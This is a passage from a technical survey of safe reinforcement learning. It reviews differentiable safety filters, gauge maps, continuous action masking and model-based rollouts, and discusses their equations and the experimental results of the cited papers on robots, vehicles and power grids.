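| 3D quadrotor | 0.6 / 2,437 | 17.5 / 50 | 132.4 / 877 | 740.8 / 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 601.5 / 1,896 | 1,880.5 / 0.2 | 12.9 / 17,502 | 2,015.2 / 0 |

AutoSafe had no violations on any system and by far the highest return on the quadrotor. The override did slightly better on glucose control, and on the four-legged robot AutoSafe's lead of 135 points is small compared with its spread of 758. The barrier filter's thousands of violations suggest that its barrier function was not valid for the more complex systems, so its results provide little evidence about properly designed projection. The baselines also do not include an override with a penalty for corrections, which would be the simplest alternative to AutoSafe.

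A further experiment shows how an override can stall learning. The task was to hold a cart 0, 10 or 20 centimetres from its centre position, while the backup controller steered it towards the centre. With a plain override, the filter's interventions declined at first, but for the 10 and 20 centimetre targets the decline stopped after about 20,000 steps, when the critic's error rose sharply. With AutoSafe, the backup controller's share kept falling. The learned $p$ was also higher for targets further from the centre, so the backup controller gained influence later. The delay improves the return but reduces caution before the trigger, since reward alone determines $p$.

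AutoSafe solves no optimisation problem during operation, and its computing time was similar to plain SAC's. On a real cart-pole system, a Raspberry Pi ran the policy 50 times a second while a workstation updated it. Cao and colleagues report that learning was safe and performance improved over three runs. They acknowledge that an inaccurate or overly conservative model can still limit exploration and performance.

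### Differentiable shields with an anticipation loss

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, keep projection but make it cheap enough to differentiate at every step. Their filter, or shield, uses a learned safety critic that predicts whether a walking robot will stay upright over a short horizon. Linearising this critic around the proposal gives a single constraint $n^\top \tilde a \ge c$, and the closest action then has a formula:

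$$\tilde a = a + \frac{\max(0,\, c - n^\top a)}{\|n\|^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}\; n .$$

The safety critic is an ensemble of five networks, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their predictions. When the networks disagree, the filter corrects the action a little less, by an amount that $\lambda_s$ controls.

This softening keeps the Jacobian from being exactly zero across the boundary, but hardly in practice. If one treats $n$ and $c$ as fixed, the remaining sensitivity in that direction is

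$$\frac{\sigma^2/\lambda_s}{\|n\|^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda_s} .$$

With the value they use, $\lambda_s = 1000$, a disagreement of 0.1 and $\|n\| = 1$, that is about one part in 100,000.

Ju and colleagues therefore need another way to move the policy towards safe actions, so they add an anticipation loss. This loss is the squared distance between the policy's mean action and the filter's output, and is closely related to the distance loss above. The rest of the training uses PPO with the probability of the proposed action, so the filter's derivative is needed only for the anticipation loss.

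Ju and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with random errors in its actions or sudden pushes. They compared their method with PPO alone and with PPO plus a conventional neural barrier filter. Their method generally had the highest success rate, especially when disturbances were frequent. PPO alone failed quickly under action errors. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the filter intervened too often and performance fell.

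These results support the safety critic more than the differentiable design. On flat ground, the safety critic recognised failures an average of 30 steps in advance, compared with 12 for a fall predictor modelled on earlier work. The main ablation varied the horizon but left the anticipation loss in place, so it does not measure what the loss contributed. The filter is also entirely learned and has no safety guarantee.

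A related test, more informative about simplified models, compared two versions of the safety critic. One evaluated only states, and its filter differentiated through a nominal simulator to predict how an action would change the next state. The other evaluated states and actions together and needed no simulator. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the nominal simulator at one point predicted a sharp drop in safety when the robot was in little danger, and the filter made unnecessary corrections. A derivative taken through a wrong model can therefore point the correction in the wrong direction. The version without the simulator was more robust to pushes but did worse when action errors were frequent.

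### Mapping the whole action range onto the safe set

Another way to avoid the zero gradient is to give up projection and rescale the agent's entire action range to fit inside the safe action set. Every output of the network then corresponds to a different safe action, so there is no aliasing. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, do this with a gauge map. The network outputs a vector $v$ whose components lie between −1 and 1. Let $Q$ be a convex safe set that contains zero in its interior and is described by the inequalities $F_i^\top w \le g_i$. Its gauge function,

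$$\gamma_Q(v) = \max_i \frac{F_i^\top v}{g_i} ,$$

measures how far $v$ reaches towards the boundary of $Q$, with a value of 1 on the boundary. The gauge map is

$$G(v \mid Q) = \frac{\|v\|_\infty}{\gamma_Q(v)}\; v ,$$

where $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest component of $v$ in absolute value. The map keeps the direction of $v$ and changes its length, so that an output 60 per cent of the way to the edge of the network's range becomes an action 60 per cent of the way to the edge of the safe set.

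Suppose the vehicle two metres from its limit can choose any speed from −10 to 4 m/s. For a network output of $v = 0.5$, the gauge is $0.5/4 = 0.125$, and the map gives $0.5/0.125 \times 0.5 = 2$ m/s. An output of 1 gives 4 m/s, and an output of −1 gives −10 m/s. If the best speed is 3 m/s, the network must output 0.75, and following the gradient from any other positive output moves it toward that value.

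A safe action set doesn't always contain zero. For instance, a vehicle that has come too close may have to reverse. Tabas and Zhang therefore shift the set by the action of a simple backup controller $Kx$, where $x$ is the state. With $\Omega(x)$ as the safe action set, the policy is

$$\pi_\theta(x) = G\big(\psi_\theta(x) \mid \Omega(x) - Kx\big) + Kx ,$$

where $\psi_\theta$ is the network. They prove that this policy is always safe, can approximate any safe policy, and has a closed form that an algorithm can differentiate. An output of zero reproduces the backup controller.

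The proof requires a linear model with bounded disturbances, a control-invariant set with flat faces, and a linear controller that keeps the system inside it. The state must also lie strictly inside that set. Nonlinear behaviour has to count as part of the disturbance, which makes the safe action set smaller.

Tabas and Zhang tested the policy on a simulated power grid with three generators, three controllable sources such as batteries, and three loads that varied at random. The policy had to keep the generators' angle deviations below 0.1 radians. It did so throughout training, and in the test runs it performed better on the control objective than the linear backup controller, which has the same guarantee. A network trained only with a penalty for violations broke the limit early in training, stayed within it later, and broke it again in testing. They didn't compare the gauge map with projection,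 so the saving in computation is inferred from the formula, not measured.

The gauge map is likely to be weaker on tasks whose best action lies on the boundary of the safe set. Projection moves any proposal that is too fast onto the boundary, but the gauge map reaches it only when a component of $v$ is exactly 1 or −1. Networks usually keep their outputs in range with an S-shaped function that approaches these values without reaching them and becomes almost flat nearby. A racing policy would therefore learn slowly near the boundary, where it needs to operate. Tabas and Zhang see the difficulty of reaching the boundary as an advantage, because it makes the policy explore the interior of the safe set. Engineers can adjust the steepness of the function to favour the interior or the boundary.

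*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) presents three such methods for stochastic policies, called continuous action masking. All three require a convex set of safe actions with a computable centre and boundary points. A predictive safety filter doesn't provide such a set, because it can only test one action at a time by searching for a plan.

The ray mask is close to the gauge map. It draws a line from the centre $c$ of the safe set through the proposal and shrinks the distance from the centre in proportion:

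$$\tilde a = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a - c) ,$$

where the two $\lambda$ terms are the distances along that line from the centre to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full action range. If the vehicle's full range is −10 to 10 m/s and its safe range −10 to 4, the centre is −3. Proposals of 5, 6 and 9 m/s then become 1.3, 1.8 and 3.5 m/s. Projection would have turned all three into 4. The mask also changes safe proposals, however, and turns 3 m/s into 0.2. It is therefore unsuitable for correcting a finished policy that has never trained with it.

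Stolz and colleagues prove that the policy gradient keeps its usual form under the ray mask and can be computed with the probability of the action the policy originally proposed. This works because the mask stretches or compresses the distribution of actions by a factor that doesn't depend on the network's parameters.

The generator mask uses zonotopes, which are sets of the form $c + G\beta$ with each component of $\beta$ between −1 and 1. The agent chooses $\beta$, and a matrix multiplication produces the action. This is very fast, but $\beta$ must have the same number of components in every state because the network's size is fixed. If $\beta$ has more components than the action, several choices of $\beta$ lead to the same action, and the gradient needs a correction, which Stolz and colleagues derive for normal distributions. Samples from a normal distribution can also fall outside the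 range from −1 to 1, so an implementation must keep $\beta$ within that range for the action to be safe.

The distributional mask sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and scales up the rest, as masking does with discrete actions. For a set with several dimensions, nobody has a formula for the result, so the program draws actions by a random walk inside the safe set, with $N^3$ steps per action for $N$ action components. The exact gradient is

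$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log \int_{\text{safe}} \pi_\theta(a' \mid s)\, da' .$$

Stolz and colleagues leave out the second term because it is too hard to compute. The term is the same for every action in a given state, so in the basic policy gradient it multiplies the average advantage. That average is zero if the advantages are exact, so the omission then causes no error. Some error remains with learned advantages and with PPO, which compares the probabilities of actions under the old and new policies.

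They tested the three masks with PPO on a navigation task, a quadrotor in two and in three dimensions, and a simulated two-legged walker. In the first three tasks the set contained the safe actions, while for the walker it reflected a limit on the power supply. All three masks learned faster and reached higher final rewards than PPO with the full action range. That baseline had no filter, so the comparison measures the benefit of restricting the actions at all. They also tested an agent whose unsafe actions were replaced with random safe ones, but not one that used projection.

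## Using the filter's model to train the agent

A mask or a differentiable projection gives the agent information about which actions the filter accepts, but not about their consequences, which the filter's model also predicts. Emam and colleagues criticized the usual way of combining SAC with a barrier filter for using neither kind of information. Training ignores how the filter changes the agent's actions, and the agent never learns from the dynamics model, even though the filter keeps improving that model from data.

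The vehicle's model, $h' = h - 0.1u$, predicts the next margin for any speed, including speeds the vehicle has never tried, so a program can use it to generate simulated transitions to train the agent. Engineers can also build the predicted margin into the reward. The agent can also use the derivative, −0.1, which gives the effect of a small change in speed on the next margin. If the filter has estimated a drift from data, adding that estimate to the model makes the simulated transitions more accurate.

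### Synthetic data in the replay buffer

Emam and colleagues' filter solves a quadratic program with a barrier condition. Its model has a known part and a Gaussian process that estimates the remaining disturbance. Their first change is to make this filter the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it.

The second change gives the agent simulated experience. The program picks a real state from the replay buffer and computes the policy's action there. The same filter corrects the action, the model predicts the next state, and a known reward function scores the step. After $k$ such steps, the program starts again from another real state. The agent trains on these simulated transitions, while the program uses the real ones to fit the Gaussian process and supply starting states.

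Engineers cannot use the filter's model to train the agent if they lack the reward function, part of the dynamics or advance knowledge of the constraints. In those cases Emam and colleagues would keep only the differentiable filter. They argue that learning is still useful when engineers know all three and could plan with model predictive control instead, because a trained policy takes much less computation to run, whereas planning is usually fast enough only if the optimisation problem is convex.

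### An earlier step: learning the corrections

In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019), Cheng, Orosz and colleagues had already tried to make the filter guide the agent. They also combined a nominal model, which could be quite poor, with a Gaussian process fitted to roughly the latest 1,000 measurements. In the simplest version of their method, the filter only corrects the agent's proposed actions. They note that this keeps the system safe but doesn't guide exploration.

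Their full method, RL-CBF, feeds past corrections back into the policy through a compensator, a neural network that learns to reproduce them. The executed action is then

$$\tilde a = a + a_{\text{comp}}(s) + a_{\text{filter}} .$$

Suppose the agent proposes 6 m/s when it is two metres from the limit, and the filter repeatedly reduces this to 4 m/s. Once the compensator has learned to subtract the 2 m/s itself, the filter receives 4 m/s and doesn't need to correct it. The agent then explores around the edge of the safe action set instead of beyond it.

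In simulations of a pendulum and of a car following others, Cheng and colleagues found that RL-CBF learned with far fewer samples than the algorithms they compared it with and stayed safe throughout. But the agent still gets only corrections and never trains on the model's predictions. Emam and colleagues add that the compensator is an approximation and can hinder learning when it is inaccurate. If the agent lowers its own proposal to 4 m/s while the compensator still subtracts 2 m/s, the vehicle moves at only 2 m/s until one of them adapts. The barrier function also has to be linear in the state, so it can describe only obstacles with flat faces.

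### What each change contributed

Emam and colleagues tested their two changes on a wheeled robot and a car. The robot had to reach a goal among round obstacles, on a slope that its nominal model left out. The car was the fourth of five in a lane and had to accelerate as little as possible without hitting its neighbours. They compared their method with SAC behind a hidden filter, and with a second baseline that added a compensator. They trained each method ten times on each task, and there were no safety violations.

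On the robot task, every method reached an optimal policy, but the agent with synthetic data learned fastest. The differentiable filter alone was only slightly better than the baselines. Emam and colleagues explain that the filter's corrections vary smoothly around a circular obstacle, so an agent can learn their effect fairly easily without derivatives. On the car task, the differentiable filter learned much faster than the baselines, with or without synthetic data. The filter on this task can make the car brake or accelerate abruptly, and when the filter is hidden from the agent, this is equivalent to a sudden change in the physics. Several runs with the plain hidden filter never produced a useful policy.

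The robot task comes closest to a direct comparison of the same filter with and without model access. Both of the new versions differentiate through the filter, but only one trains on the model's predictions. There seems to be no experiment that gives only the model to an agent that otherwise has no access to the filter. Without one, Emam and colleagues' results don't show how much the model alone would help such an agent. They also plot learning against real episodes, so the curves don't include the computation for the simulated steps, each of which requires solving the filter's quadratic program.

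### How errors add up in a simulation

A model that is good enough for filtering may still mislead an agent. In the vehicle example, if the model leaves out the drift of 0.05 metres per step, a one-step filter's prediction is off by that amount each time. The error doesn't build up, because the filter measures the true margin again before its next decision.

Each step of a simulated run, or rollout, starts from the model's previous prediction. For a fixed sequence of speeds, the error after $k$ steps is $0.05k$ metres, so a 20-step rollout ends one metre from where the real vehicle would be. If the task is to stop half a metre before the limit, a 20-step sequence that succeeds in simulation would take the real vehicle half a metre past the limit. The agent would receive simulated reward for a manoeuvre that the real filter should prevent it from completing.

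The error grows more slowly if the actions respond to the state. When the filter's rule $u \le 2h$ sets the speed at every step, the gap between the real and the simulated vehicle never exceeds 25 centimetres, because the real vehicle is closer to the limit and drives more slowly. Unstable systems magnify the error instead. If the dynamics increased the existing gap by 20 per cent per step, as might happen with a falling pole, the same five centimetres per step would lead to a gap of 9.3 metres after 20 steps.

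A model's derivatives can be more robust to error than its predictions. With the drift included, the next margin is $h - 0.1u - 0.05$, and its derivative with respect to speed is still −0.1. A constant error therefore leaves the derivative correct, though an algorithm may still evaluate it at the wrong states. But an error that depends on the action makes the derivative itself wrong. If the real vehicle responded to only half of each command, the model's derivative would be twice the true one.

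### Short rollouts, uncertainty limits and real data

The standard remedy is to simulate only a few steps at a time. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) replaced a few long rollouts with many short ones, each starting from a real state in the replay buffer. Emam and colleagues use the same scheme. For the vehicle, twenty rollouts of one step produce as many transitions as one rollout of twenty steps, but each transition from the short rollouts is off by at most five centimetres.

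Janner and colleagues also derive a bound on the real return $\eta$ of a policy in terms of its return with $k$-step rollouts, $\eta_k$. After collecting terms, it reads

$$\eta \ge \eta_k - 2 r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right] .$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's error per step under the current policy. As rollouts get longer, the first term shrinks because they depend less on what the old policy did, while the second grows because model errors accumulate. Comparing the bound at $k$ and $k+1$ steps shows that another step improves it as long as $\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_m$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best length is 69 steps for a model error of 0.05, 11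 steps for 0.09, and zero for 0.1 or more.

The bound explains the trade-off better than it predicts a rollout length. It measures errors by total variation distance, which depends on how much two probability distributions overlap, not how far apart they are. For a vehicle without random noise, a one-millimetre drift would count as the largest possible error. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that a more pessimistic version of their bound, which doesn't use a measured error for the current policy, always favours not using the model. Their experiments support short rollouts more strongly than the bound does, because their algorithm learned from less data than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free ones.

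Rollouts can also be too short. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that reducing their length to zero minimises the error but makes the policy optimise only the immediate reward. A critic can reduce this problem by estimating the reward after the rollout ends.

An algorithm can end each simulated rollout when the model becomes too uncertain, instead of fixing the length in advance. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts rollouts in this way. If the filter's data show that the vehicle drifts between 0.03 and 0.05 metres per step, the simulation can use 0.04 as its best estimate and be wrong by at most 0.01. With a limit of 0.1 metres on the total uncertainty, it could run for ten steps. The filter should still assume 0.05, because it needs the worst case. The limit doesn't help with errors that the uncertainty estimate misses, for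 instance because the engineers collected all the data on a still day.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, mentions the further option of training a model that predicts a whole trajectory at once, so that it doesn't build on its own predictions.

Mixing simulated transitions with real ones also reduces the error in the critic's training data, but doesn't remove it. If half of the data for a given state and speed are real and half come from the model, which omits drift, the critic learns from an average drift of 0.025 metres. Mixing helps least where the agent has little real experience, which is also where simulated data would be most useful.

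### One learned model for the filter and the agent

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* combines these precautions in an algorithm called Dyna-SAuR. It needs a definition of failure and some initial data, but no nominal model. Each iteration trains the model on real data, the filter in simulation, and the agent on both real and simulated data. The model is an ensemble of seven neural networks, and each iteration adds 40,000 real steps to its training data.

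Two limits on uncertainty keep the simulation reliable. The first applies to each prediction. Exceeding it during the filter's training counts as a failure, just as a fall does, so the filter learns to keep the system where the model is accurate. The second applies to the uncertainty accumulated over a rollout, and exceeding it ends the rollout but does not count as a failure. As the data grow, the model becomes reliable over a larger region, and the next filter can be less restrictive.

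The filter divides the action range in two with a flat boundary and projects rejected actions onto the permitted side. A network outputs a vector $u$ of length below 1, from which the algorithm computes the condition $w^\top a \ge b$ with

$$w = \frac{u}{\|u\|_2}, \qquad b = (2\|u\|_2 - 1)\,\|w\|_1 .$$

For a cart whose motor force ranges from −1 to 1, $u = 0.75$ permits only forces of at least 0.5, while $u = -0.25$ permits any force up to 0.5. A longer $u$ makes the filter stricter, so training penalises the vector's length to avoid unnecessary corrections.

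The filter's training also produces a safety margin. The filter earns 1 for each step without failure and loses $1/(1-\gamma)$ when it fails. If its value estimate $Q$ is exact, the expected number of steps to failure is at least

$$\log_\gamma \frac{1 - (1-\gamma)Q}{2} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value of 0 means at least 69 steps on average, and a value of 80 means at least 229. Dyna-SAuR gives the agent the simulated transitions and a penalty equal to the size of each correction, but not this margin. It stores the proposed action to train the agent and the executed action to train the model, because only the executed action affects the real dynamics.

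The experiments used ten random seeds on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track. In the other, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables had to move forward without jumping too high or tilting too far. The three baselines were PPO-Lagrangian, which limits the expected number of failures; DH-RL, which learns a similar filter by direct interaction; and Infoprop-Dyna, which trains an agent on a similar ensemble without any filter.

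Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than each of them, with at most one per run on the cart task. Its return was the best of the safe methods on the cart and about equal to PPO-Lagrangian's on the walker. Infoprop-Dyna had a higher return on both tasks but failed far more often. This comparison shows how much the filter lowers return and how many failures it prevents. It doesn't show how much the simulated data helped the agent, because no agent trained behind the same filter using only real steps.

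The failure counts also leave out any failures during the collection of the initial data. This took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4,000,000 for the walker, as many as in 100 iterations of the algorithm. The steps were collected using existing controllers with added noise and no safety constraints, so on a real machine they could include many falls. The comparison is still fair because the baselines started with the same number of uncounted steps, but that doesn't make the whole procedure safe.

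A separate check supports the uncertainty limit. For the first five models from one run on the cart task, every tested state and action inside the trusted region had a one-step error below 0.01, measured as a distance in the state space. The models were accurate in a considerably larger region than the trusted one, so the limit was cautious. However, the check covered only single steps and two slices of the cart's state space, and the walker's 17 variables leave much more room for undetected errors. The walker's return also stagnated after a strong start, which the paper takes as a sign that the trusted region grows too slowly in large state spaces.

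### One predictor for the reward and the filter

Some models can predict far enough ahead in a single step. Paredes and Hereid (2026), in *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction*, treat the humanoid robot Digit as an inverted pendulum on its standing foot. The model's state consists of the horizontal position of the centre of mass and the angular momentum about the foot. For forward motion, it predicts the position at the end of the next footstep as

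$$p_{k+1} = a L_k - c\,u_k ,$$

where $L_k$ is the angular momentum, $u_k$ is where the swinging foot lands relative to the centre of mass, and $a$ and $c$ are constants. For a centre of mass one metre high and footsteps of 0.35 seconds, $c$ is about 1.7, so landing one centimetre further forward shifts the predicted position by 1.7 centimetres.

Paredes and Hereid use this kind of prediction for both training and filtering. With $B$ as a barrier function, such as the distance between the feet minus a minimum of eight centimetres, they define

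$$s = B_{k+1} - B_k + \gamma_B B_k .$$

The condition $s \ge 0$ has the same form as the vehicle's rule $h' \ge 0.8h$, which corresponds to $\gamma_B = 0.2$. In training, the robot's reward is reduced by $\eta\,(e^{-k_s s} - 1)$ whenever $s$ is negative, where $\eta$ and $k_s$ are positive constants. Like the first term of CBF-RL's barrier reward, this penalty has a nonzero slope right up to the limit. When the trained policy runs, a filter moves the planned foothold to the nearest one that satisfies the condition. This takes only a few comparisons because each coordinate of the foothold has at most two permitted intervals.

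They trained one policy with the safety reward and one without, and tested each in a physics simulator with and without the filter. Digit had to walk at up to 1.2 m/s on flat ground while a force of 300 newtons in each horizontal direction pushed it for 0.4 seconds at a time. The table shows the robot's total violation of the minimum foot distance, scaled so that the worst case is 1.

| Training | Filter off | Filter on |
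|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Task and safety reward | 0.13 | 0 |

The safety reward alone reduced violations more than the filter alone. The filter only guarantees that the planned foothold is safe in the pendulum model, and the robot's low-level controller doesn't reach that foothold exactly. Training with the safety reward led to wider steps, which leave room for these errors. Using the reward and the filter together eliminated the measured violations but caused larger swings in sideways speed.

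Each score comes from a single simulated trial, so the differences may not be reliable. The comparison also doesn't test an agent with access to the model against one without it, because even the task reward includes a term for matching the angular momentum that the pendulum model predicts. Both policies also receive observations chosen with that model in mind. The filter didn't run during training, so this approach, unlike CBF-RL, does not make training safe.

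### Tuning the filter through simulated rollouts

The model can also help engineers adapt the filter to the policy. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that arises even when the model is exact. If a robot's goal lies directly behind a round pillar, the controller pushes the robot forwards and the filter cancels the push, so the robot stops at the pillar and stays there. Control theorists call this resting point an undesired equilibrium. If it is stable, robots that start nearby also end up there.

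Chen and colleagues tune the controller and the filter together. They adjust the controller's gain, the coefficient $\alpha$ in the barrier condition, and a matrix $R$ that determines which corrections count as small. For a robot that moves at exactly the commanded velocity, the filtered action is

$$\tilde a = a + \max(0, -\psi)\,\frac{R\,\nabla h}{\nabla h^\top R\,\nabla h} ,$$

where $\psi$ is again the amount by which the proposal satisfies the condition. With equal weights, the correction points straight back from the pillar. A different $R$ can tilt it. If the robot is touching the pillar and proposes 6 m/s straight ahead, the matrix

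$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns this into 0 m/s forwards and 3 m/s sideways. The robot then slides along the pillar instead of stopping.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm searches for good parameters by simulating the filtered system from 512 random starting points at each update. It adds the squared distance from the goal at the end to a smaller penalty for distance along the way. It then differentiates this total through every simulated step, using the derivatives of both the dynamics and the filter. They prove that if the initial controller is stable without the filter, every later version is stable too, so engineers can stop training at any point.

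In a circular region, the untuned system had two undesired equilibria, one of them stable, and neither appeared after tuning. With a single round obstacle, theory predicts that this kind of controller must have at least one undesired equilibrium, and only one, which was unstable, appeared to remain after tuning. In the hardest test, with five elliptical obstacles inside a box, three stable undesired equilibria disappeared after tuning, and the simulated robot reached the goal from every sampled starting point.

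All of these tests used a point in a plane with a known and exact model, and the stability proof covers only linear systems. With an inexact model, the tuning could remove some of the safety margin. An engineer might choose a small $\alpha$ to leave room for a vehicle that travels further in each step than the model predicts. In a simulation without that error, the extra room has no benefit, so the algorithm will increase $\alpha$ if that brings the vehicle to its goal sooner.

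### Keeping the policy independent of its filter

Tuning the policy and the filter together makes sense if they will always run together. Emam and colleagues also studied what happens when the constraints change after training. An agent trained behind a filter learns low values for the areas around the training obstacles, because the filter slowed it down or diverted it there. In a new environment, it may avoid places that are now free.

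Their remedy is a small change to the critic's update. The critic still learns from the executed action $\tilde a$, but the program doesn't apply the filter to the next proposal:

$$q(s, \tilde a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, q(s', \pi(s')) .$$

This mismatch between executed actions and unfiltered proposals is normally a problem because the critic has to extrapolate. Here the extrapolation helps, because the critic learns to value each state almost as if there were no obstacles. The filter still corrects every real action, so training stays as safe as before.

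They tested the trained policies in 200 new obstacle layouts, each with a filter for the new obstacles. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

| Training | Wheeled robot | Planar quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles and no filter | 81% | 87% |
| Filter, not differentiated | 21% | 34% |
| Differentiable filter | 17% | 52% |
| Differentiable filter, modified critic | 63% | 69% |

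Differentiating through the filter did not reliably make the policy easier to transfer, and on the wheeled robot it performed slightly worse than the baseline. The modified critic closed much of the gap with training without obstacles. It requires a record of the executed action, so an agent could not learn this way if the filter did not reveal that action.
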